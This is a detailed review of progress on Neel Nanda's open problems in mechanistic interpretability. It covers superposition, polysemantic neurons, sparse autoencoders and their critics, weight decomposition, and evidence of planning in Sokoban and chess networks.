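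In a hackathon project, Pona found that dropout generally inhibits superposition in toy models, except in some cases where the features vary in importance. According to a comment on *Superposition and Dropout*, this is probably because dropout makes each feature's direction vary, so the network can't pack features as tightly. The item is solved only for toy models, and multilayer transformers may behave differently.

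**Non-uniform sparsity (4.4).** This problem has been solved. When five features form a pentagon, making one more common pushes the others away from it. If that feature becomes rare enough, the network suddenly stops representing it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. In experiments with a thousand or more features, Liu and colleagues found that common features get longer vectors with small overlaps, while rare ones overlap more.

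**GELU (4.10 and 4.11).** Like ReLU, GELU mostly passes positive numbers and suppresses negative ones, but the change is gradual. In the pentagon above, it would turn the outputs 1, 0.31 and −0.81 into 0.84, 0.19 and −0.17. This reduces positive interference but lets some negative interference through. With these fixed weights and only feature 1 present, the total squared error falls from 0.19 with ReLU to 0.16 with GELU. A trained network would adjust its weights, so this doesn't show what it would learn. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the conditions for superposition change considerably with the activation function. Item 4.10 is partly solved. The *Card View for COP* lists a volunteer for both items in May 2023 but no results.

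**Attention heads (4.15).** Anthropic's first toy model of superposition in attention heads turned out not to need superposition, because one head that copies and another that does the opposite solve it exactly. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a better example, in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens. When those tokens are 3 and 4, one head boosts every answer compatible with 3 and another boosts every answer compatible with 4, so only the right answer gets a boost from both.

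Olah, Carter and colleagues instead started with several known attention patterns and trained a model with too few heads to give each pattern its own. The resulting geometry strongly resembled the geometry in the 2022 paper. Thaman, Rigg and colleagues looked for the same effect in a toy model of addition in *Experiments in Superposition*, a project that grew out of Nanda's list. About a year after announcing this line of research, Anthropic's team reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had found significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models. It also found that some attention features were spread across layers. The item is only partly solved, because researchers know less about how the heads deal with interference than about whether attention superposition occurs.

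**Memorisation and double descent (3.24 and 3.29).** In a follow-up published in January 2023, Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic trained the toy model on a fixed set of examples. With few examples, the network gave each example its own direction and arranged the examples, instead of the features, in regular polygons. With many examples, it stored the features as before. In between, the test loss rose and then fell, a pattern called double descent. Marius Hobbhahn independently replicated most of these findings.

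Item 3.24 is also about transformers that memorise random strings. John Morris and co-workers measured this in 2025 and found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter and that double descent begins when the data exceed this capacity, which fits the toy model well. The item is only partly solved, because measuring capacity doesn't explain how a transformer retrieves a particular string. "Explore Deep Double Descent" (3.29) is too open-ended for a verdict, though researchers have done what it suggests.

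There is less evidence on the other items. In this table, "no recorded answer" does not necessarily mean that a problem is unanswered, because many relevant papers are never added to the tracker.

| Items | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, 4.3 | Variants of the absolute-value model, including other functions | Partly solved: Thaman and colleagues repeated the experiment with several non-linear functions |
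| 4.5, 4.13 | Functions of pairs of inputs, and many more outputs than inputs | Partly solved, for detecting pairs of features |
| 4.14 | Computation in superposition across several layers | Partly solved: it is possible in theory |
| 4.23 | How the heads in the IOI circuit communicate | Partly solved: Jack Merullo and co-workers found in 2024 that some of the signals use only a few dimensions |
| 4.24 | Whether word position has its own dimensions | Partly solved: Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong found in 2023 that position takes up few dimensions, nearly at right angles to the rest |
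| 4.6–4.9, 4.11, 4.12, 4.16, 4.19, 4.21, 4.22, 4.25–4.28 | Other toy variants and searches for particular structures in language models | No recorded answer |

### Looking for pentagons in language models

Item 4.25 is to find one of the toy model's geometric arrangements in a language model's residual stream. The circle of weekdays resembles one because it fits seven features into two dimensions, but it is better evidence of a useful shape for computation than of efficient packing. The days appear in calendar order, and the language model uses the circle to calculate with them. In the toy model, features are packed together only to save space, and the order of independent features makes no difference.

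In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues found that language models represent categories such as mammal, bird and fish as the corners of triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents. These shapes also resemble those in the toy model, but any three points not in a line form a triangle, and any four not in a plane form a tetrahedron. The shapes would support the prediction only if they were unusually regular and the features shared fewer dimensions than they need to avoid interference.

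Opposite pairs would be easier to test, and Nanda thought they were the most likely arrangement. The cosine between two opposite directions is −1. In GPT-2 Small, if the 50,257 token directions were random, the most opposite partner of a typical token would have a cosine of only about −0.15. A newcomer could therefore subtract the average direction that all tokens share, then search the embedding for pairs with cosines far below −0.15. To be evidence of superposition, the pairs would have to be unrelated tokens that rarely occur together, because tokens with opposite meanings might also point in opposite directions.

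Researchers also can't always recognise interference. In a 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic broke down a one-layer transformer's prediction of the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE" into contributions from the current token, attention and the MLP. They could calculate every contribution exactly, but it was unclear which weights improved the model's predictions in some context and which were interference. In the 2022 toy model, the difference is obvious because its designers chose the features and know what each output should be.

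## Questions about neurons and the move to sparse autoencoders

In 2022, individual neurons were the obvious place to look for a language model's features. In Nanda's list, items 1.1 to 1.8, items 4.29 to 4.44 and all of category 9 are mostly about neurons. Together these make up 87 items, about a quarter of the list.

A typical project on one of these items would go as follows:

1. Browse Nanda's Neuroscope site for a neuron whose most activating texts have something in common.
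2. Guess what the neuron represents, then try new texts that should and shouldn't activate it.
3. Work out from the weights how the model computes this, and what the neuron does to the prediction.

Most problems in category 9 stop after the second step, while items 1.1 to 1.5 require the third. The "ice cream" neuron in item 1.3 shows what a full explanation would involve. At the token "cream", an attention head brings the information that the previous token was "ice". Suppose each word adds 1 to the neuron's input and the bias is −1.5. With a ReLU, the neuron's activation is 0.5 after "ice cream" and 0 after either word alone. When the neuron is active, its output weights raise the logit of "sundae". A researcher would have to find numbers like these in the real weights and show that nothing else activates the neuron.

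### Why polysemantic neurons were an obstacle

That last requirement is usually impossible to meet, because most neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemanticity also makes the first step unreliable. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to many different word combinations, including "prime factors". Yet in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 texts would have concluded that the neuron responds to German words about beauty.

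Anthropic's first remedy was to change the network. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and co-workers replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

This favours activity concentrated in one neuron. If four neurons receive 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first outputs 3.8. If they receive 2, 2, 0 and 0, the first two output only 0.9 each. In most of the models, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable on a quick look rose from about 35% to 60%. But the models performed well only with an extra LayerNorm after the SoLU, which can scale the weak, spread-out activity back up. The researchers suspected that superposition was still present but harder to see. About ten of Nanda's items follow up on this work, such as comparing SoLU with GELU (4.37) and looking for features that pass through the LayerNorm in this way (4.39).

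Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small example. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off.

| The neuron is on for | What the network can predict | Average loss |
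|---|---|---|
| A only | A with certainty, and otherwise a guess among three tokens | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | Always a guess between two tokens | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

A polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss than a neuron for a single feature, so training will favour it. This holds for the cross-entropy loss that language models use, but with squared error a network may do just as well with the single-feature neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activations alone would not produce a language model whose neurons each represent one feature. They left the model unchanged and trained a second network to separate its features.

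### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer and tries to write them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a strength for every feature,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ),

then reconstructs the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training minimises the average of

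‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with activation 1. The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, with a total strength of 2. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction between them, that feature alone gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41. The penalty on total strength therefore favours the diagonal as long as the two neurons are often active together, which is how the method can find features that don't line up with neurons.

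The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. If a single feature has a true strength of 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns it 1.8. Later versions reduce this shrinkage, for example by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of features for each input.

### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They studied an autoencoder with 4,096 features most closely.

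One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Setting it to its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model write Arabic script instead. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small fraction of what activates it.

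The researchers picked this example because it was easy to test, so they also checked a broader sample. One of them rated 412 samples of activity from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale went up to 14, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis.

It is harder to say how much of the layer the features explain. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%, but it has 256 times as many features as the layer's 512 neurons.

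Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. He also checked how many neurons each feature's direction was spread over. One neuron was enough to describe 4% of the features, two to ten were enough for another 4%, and the other 92% were spread over many.

He then added a note on the superposition category to his list, writing that sparse autoencoders change "the landscape of what problems matter here". In another note, dated 19 July 2024, he called the whole sequence "fairly out of date" because "it doesn't at all discuss Sparse Autoencoders".

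### What researchers learned about neurons anyway

Researchers answered some of the neuron questions without dictionary learning, so Nanda's notes don't mean that all of them were superseded. Many items in this part of the list require only an example, so one well-documented neuron can be enough.

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features by training probes that could each use only a few neurons. Three neurons in one layer were enough to detect the phrase "social security", for instance. Each neuron also responds to many other phrases, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three is high almost only for "social security". This solves item 9.47, on finding a feature represented by several neurons, and is a plausible answer to how a model tells apart the meanings of a polysemantic neuron (4.29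 and 4.30).

The three neurons are compatible with Nanda's 92% because the two studies measured different things. A probe finds the smallest set of neurons needed to detect a feature, while a dictionary direction includes every neuron whose activation the feature tends to change. Item 4.31, finding all the neurons that represent a feature and determining whether there are few or many, is therefore only partly solved.

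The probes also found neurons in the middle layers that seem to have one meaning, such as a neuron for French text. Setting this neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. These findings solve item 9.6, on neurons that detect the kind of text. They only partly solve item 9.45, which is to find a genuinely monosemantic neuron, because the French neuron also fires on French names in English text and any sample could miss a very rare second meaning. Another neuron detected the titles of research papers almost perfectly in a test set, but more than half of its activity in the wider sample was on section headings.

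#### Neurons that recur in different models

Items 9.54 and 9.55 are about whether similar models learn similar neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random seeds. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity was most correlated with it over 100 million tokens. They subtracted a baseline from each correlation, namely the best correlation they could get using random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

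Most of these neurons have clear meanings. Some respond to a particular letter and to words beginning with it. At least one such neuron exists for each of 18 of the 26 letters, which makes them a good example of a neuron family (9.29). Others respond to the position in the text (9.34) or to whether the previous token contained a comma, regardless of the current token (9.56).

The same study identified how some neurons affect the rest of the model. One in the last layer has large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. It appears to control the model's confidence by lengthening the residual stream, which makes the final LayerNorm shrink the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 4 higher than another's before the neuron acts, the model gives that token 98% of their combined probability. If the neuron doubles the length of the stream, the difference falls to 2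 and the share to 88%. Fixing the neuron at higher values made the predictions less certain without changing their order much, although in some cases it made them more certain.

Late layers also contain many neurons that lower the logits of a group of tokens, such as years. The neurons that suppress years are most active when the next token is a year (9.51). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they correct the overconfidence of other neurons that predict years, but didn't test this. They also found that neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions are active on most tokens and are mostly in the early layers. Nanda had guessed that such neurons erase information the model no longer needs (9.25). The pattern is new evidence, but nobody has explained it.

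*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five models through training. Universal neurons appear early, and over 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them raises the loss significantly, but they are too few to explain most of what a model does.

In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo used activation patching to find another well-understood neuron in GPT-2 Large. It raises the logit of "an". As with the confidence neuron, its effect is better understood than the computation that activates it. So item 1.5, on reverse engineering a neuron in a model with two or more layers, is only partly solved.

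### Asking GPT-4 to explain neurons

Item 6.39 is about using a language model to interpret neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation.
2. Using only the explanation, a language model predicts the activations on other texts.
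3. The score is how well the predictions match the real activations.

The procedure needs no human effort, but most of its explanations are poor. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the 307,000 explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the study that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, though asking it to look for counterexamples and revise its answer helped.

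A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to GPT-4's most confident explanations. The first checked whether the neuron is active on all the texts that fit the explanation and no others, and the explanations had high error rates. The second checked whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept, and the explanations had little or no success. The problem is partly solved, since researchers can automate writing explanations but still have to check them.

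### Which items were superseded

The table uses the tracker's numbers, which from 9.15 onwards are one higher than those in Nanda's post. It leaves out the open-ended items 1.6, 1.23, 9.1, 9.61 and 9.62.

| Verdict | Items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1.7, 9.3, 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 9.29, 9.34, 9.47, 9.49, 9.56 | The item asks for an example, and researchers have documented one |
| Partly solved | 1.5, 1.8, 4.29–4.31, 4.35, 4.36, 4.38, 6.39, 9.14, 9.18, 9.25, 9.36, 9.41, 9.42, 9.45, 9.51, 9.53 | The evidence comes from other models, or leaves the mechanism unexplained |
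| Superseded | 1.1–1.4, 4.32 | Researchers turned from reverse engineering neurons to studying learned features |
| Superseded | 9.2, 9.7, 9.13, 9.15–9.17, 9.19–9.24, 9.60 | A dictionary lists features directly, so few people still search neuron by neuron |
| Superseded | 4.37, 4.39–4.41, 9.43, 9.44, 9.52, 9.54, 9.55 | Interest in SoLU faded when autoencoders could be trained on ordinary models |
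| Unanswered | 1.9–1.22, 4.33, 4.34, 4.42–4.44 and the rest of category 9 | No work found that answers them |

Dictionaries solved one of the items, 9.49, which was to find a feature that is spread over many neurons without strongly activating any of them. The Arabic feature fits this description.

Items 1.9 to 1.22 are easy to misclassify. They belong to the category on toy language models, but most are about how a model changes when it gains a layer or an MLP, and no later method has made that question pointless. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists a volunteer for item 1.9, dated May 2025, and no results for any of these items.

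### What dictionaries are good for

An item counts as superseded whether or not its replacement was better. The best argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal a feature nobody thought to look for, in a model of any size. In 2024 Adly Templeton and co-workers at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions and even described itself as the bridge.

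In the same year, Samuel Marks and co-workers used features to repair a biased classifier. It had been trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. A person read descriptions of the features the classifier used, and the researchers deleted the features about gender. After some retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The same procedure worked less well with neurons. The researchers needed no examples of female professors or male nurses, which made this the kind of success that supporters of dictionaries had hoped for.

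Features also made it possible to trace circuits through MLPs, as in the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A dictionary alone does not trace circuits, because it describes what a layer represents and not how the weights compute it, which is the subject of items 1.1 to 1.5.

### The evidence against them

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, published negative results on using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds that weren't in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. A probe restricted to one autoencoder feature failed, and one that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did worse on new kinds of request. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost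 some of the relevant information. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, less than a year after Nanda had cited them as a reason his list was out of date.

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and co-workers, including Nanda, ran a broader test in 2025. They compared probes on 113 datasets, in settings where a dictionary might be expected to help, such as when examples are scarce or many labels are wrong. Probes that used dictionary features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods a researcher could choose from gave no consistent advantage.

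Both studies are about concepts that someone could already name and label. Kenny Peng and co-workers replied in 2025 that this is the wrong use for a dictionary, whose strength is discovering unknown concepts. The reply is fair to the method, and the biased classifier is a good example of such discovery. But it would also make dictionaries the wrong tool for many of the items in category 9, which name a concept in advance, such as a line's level of indentation or a word in LaTeX. For these, a probe is probably the better replacement for a neuron search.

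#### Do two dictionaries agree?

A more basic question is whether the features belong to the model at all. Bricken and colleagues had good evidence that they do. They found an Arabic feature in each of two separately trained transformers, with a correlation of 0.91 between them, though they had chosen that feature for its clarity. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. When each dictionary had 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

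Other researchers think better training can fix much of this. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the original penalty had more features in common than those that keep a fixed number of features. Xiangchen Song and co-workers reported in 2025 that a well-chosen setup of the fixed-number kind could also reach high consistency, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. Neurons still have an advantage, because two people who download the same model will always find the same neurons in it but may find different features if they trained different dictionaries.

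#### Comparisons with random networks

The ratings that made features look much better than neurons also need a baseline. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Human ratings were lower than for the trained model, but the median automated score was higher. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which is easy to explain and predict. In 2025 Thomas Heap and co-workers found similar automated scores for trained and random versions of the Pythia models. A high automated score may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than what the model has learned.

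Anton Korznikov and co-workers applied the same idea to the autoencoder in 2026. They replaced parts of it, such as the directions of its features, with random values that training could not freely change. These weakened versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, ordinary autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

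This is the most damaging result so far, because it casts doubt on the measures researchers had used to show progress. A dictionary's average score is no longer good evidence that its features are the right ones. The result doesn't invalidate the causal tests on individual features, such as those on Arabic.

Results on changing a model's behaviour are more mixed. Zhengxuan Wu and co-workers found in 2025 that amplifying dictionary features steered a model less well than simple alternatives, including prompting. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Some features detect a concept in the input and others affect the output, but few do both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

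With dictionaries, researchers can quickly find out that a model represents something, and with care they can confirm this for one feature at a time. That was the easier part of the questions about neurons that dictionaries displaced. Researchers still mostly don't know how the weights compute a feature, which was the point of items 1.1 to 1.4.

### The return to neurons and weights

These difficulties have led some researchers back to studying neurons. In November 2025, Aryaman Arora and co-workers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that language-model circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of dictionary features. About a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. They also found small groups of neurons for the separate steps in questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital,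 and changed the model's answer by intervening on those neurons.

This is consistent with the evidence for polysemanticity. A neuron can have ten meanings over the whole training set but only one that matters on a particular task, so researchers who want to know how a model answers a specific question may not need the other nine.

#### Models with very few connections

In the same month, Leo Gao and co-workers at OpenAI published another attempt to build a more interpretable model. They trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. This method limits the connections, whereas Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active at once. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers with the same overall performance.

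One of these circuits bears on item 9.18, which asks whether a model tracks how deeply brackets nest in code. The model had to close a Python list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. If this is right, the average should fall too low in a long nested list, and the model should close it with one bracket instead of two. With two open brackets, the average is 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.01 over 200. Gao and co-workers tried long lists, and the model made this mistake.

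Predicting a new failure from the mechanism is better evidence than most neuron studies provide. The problem is still only partly solved, because an ordinary model might count brackets differently. Sparse models of this kind also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they cannot yet replace large language models.

#### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a dictionary to the weights themselves. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and co-workers introduced a version in January 2025. They write a network's weights as a sum of components,

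W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and look for components that are simple and of which only a few are necessary for any one input. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the method recovers five components, each containing the direction of one feature. A dictionary trained on the activations might find the same five directions, but it wouldn't say which weights produce them.

Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more stable version in June 2025. It learns to predict how much each component matters on a given input, then randomly weakens the components it predicts don't matter. If the output changes, the prediction was wrong and training corrects it. Ablation is therefore part of the method rather than a check added afterwards. Both papers tested the approach on small networks whose correct decomposition was known, which are much simpler than language models.

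### Which questions are worth asking again

Browsing Neuroscope for neurons that represent particular concepts from a list (9.13 to 9.24) and comparing SoLU with GELU are no longer good uses of time. Some other old questions have become more interesting.

**Reverse engineering one neuron (1.1 to 1.3).** In 2022 a newcomer had to pick a neuron and hope that it had one meaning. Now it is better to train several one-layer models from different seeds and pick a neuron that recurs across them. Such "universal" neurons were usually interpretable in GPT-2, and a neuron's effect on the logits is easy to calculate in a one-layer model. The remaining work is to explain the neuron's input from the embedding and the attention heads, then predict its activation on new text.

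**Very wide MLPs (4.42).** Nanda asked what happens in a small model with 100 times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. If neurons are polysemantic only because there are too few of them, most should become monosemantic. The example with features A to D suggests they may not, because sharing a neuron can lower the loss even without superposition. The experiment would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher would have to check for very rare features, since the model might use the extra neurons to learn more of them and still represent several with the same neuron.

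**The bugs of small models (1.18 to 1.22).** A one-layer attention-only model can learn to predict "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". But what a head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current word, so the model also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". An MLP could fix this by combining the two words, much as the "ice cream" neuron does. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does. Checking this would be a good first test for comparing neurons, dictionary features and weight components, because the correct behaviour is known in advance and the model is small enough to examine completely.

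## Image models and game-playing agents

Categories 7 and 8 cover image models and reinforcement learning, which Nanda knew less about than language models. He expected networks trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to be even harder to reverse engineer than ordinary ones. Few readers seem to have tried these problems. The tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists no finished work on any of the 40 items, and its only note about work in progress dates from April 2023. But researchers have answered one of the questions, whether an agent learns to plan, more thoroughly than most questions about language models.

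The numbers below are the tracker's, which from 8.10 onwards are one higher than those in Nanda's post.

### Does a Sokoban agent plan?

Item 8.15 concerns agents that Arthur Guez and colleagues trained in 2019 to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The agents were model-free, meaning they had no built-in simulator for trying out moves. But they solved more levels when they had to wait a few steps before moving, which suggested that they used the time to plan. Nanda wanted evidence of planning from inside the network.

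The network runs its three layers three times for every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the numbers at a square. Some probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever would, and others predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes that read only the visible board. The box predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

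The network might represent these routes without using them, so Bush and colleagues also changed them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. Each probe has a direction w for each of its answers, and adding w to the activations g at a square,

g′ = g + w,

pushes the network towards that answer. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size achieved 27.8% and 4.1%.

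Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it had apparently learned to circle to gain time to compute. The researchers found the plan harder to change on these levels. The box moved in the direction they chose only 49% of the time, partly because the agent resisted pushes that would obviously ruin the level.

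### How the agent builds a plan

The two groups disagreed about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues thought the agent built its plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find where it stored the value of each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't compare several plans and choose the best.

Some of the same researchers then went through the network's channels and weights by hand. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the 96 channels represent the plan directly. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds routes in four steps:

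1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Particular groups of weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
4. If two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

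Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The agent has to push it right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first step might activate the "right" channel at columns 2 and 5. Extending the plan forwards from column 2 adds column 3, and extending it backwards from column 5 adds column 4, which completes the route.

To test this, the researchers stopped the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, which reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also used the explanation to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, longer routes became stable and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. Four networks trained from other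 random seeds had the same kinds of kernels.

This mostly resolves the disagreement in favour of Bush and colleagues. The agent develops competing routes and selects one, although a route's strength doesn't measure its length. Short routes tend to win because their two ends meet sooner. Someone who reserves "search" for programs that score complete plans could still object, but the evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them doesn't depend on this definition.

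Item 8.15 is therefore solved. The same work only partly solves item 8.16, on interpreting a small agent in a grid world, because 21 of the channels still have no clear interpretation. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* tries another approach in a toy environment. Bush and colleagues partly answered item 8.21, which is about extending such an analysis to training, by finding that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its representations of the plan formed.

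*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) later used the Sokoban question to test AI agents as researchers. A group of six agents received the trained network and the research question, but not the original paper or web access. On average, the group's reports contained 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. The group did best on probing and worse on interventions, and it did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, since it had been public for over a year. However, other research systems built on some of the same models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole result.

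### Does Leela Chess Zero look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which proposes a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should matter before the knight has moved. To test this, they made a small change to the board that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one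 square at a time.

Patching the square of the third move (h4 in this example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55. One attention head, L12H12, often moved information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Deleting the single attention weight that carries this information, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

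These results show that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how it evaluates what it finds. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence for the seventh was weak, and the effects varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz also studied puzzles with two good lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to consider more than one line.

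Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move, however. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move after a middle layer, but its final choice was wrong, even though the signs of look-ahead were still there. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and when the researchers steered the network away from this bias, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Because 87.3% of them involve a sacrifice, a general push towards aggressive play might have helped anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bias towards safe moves affects the network's choice than that the network had already found the right move by looking ahead.

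Item 8.4 is narrower and requires only some finding about how a feature in Leela is computed. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention and MLP layers of a newer Leela network with sparse, more interpretable substitutes. They then changed individual features to see which later features and moves depended on them. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and rated a pawn capture higher. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that overweighted the defensive role of a pawn on g2. This is enough to solve item 8.4, although nobody has worked out the complete look-ahead algorithm.

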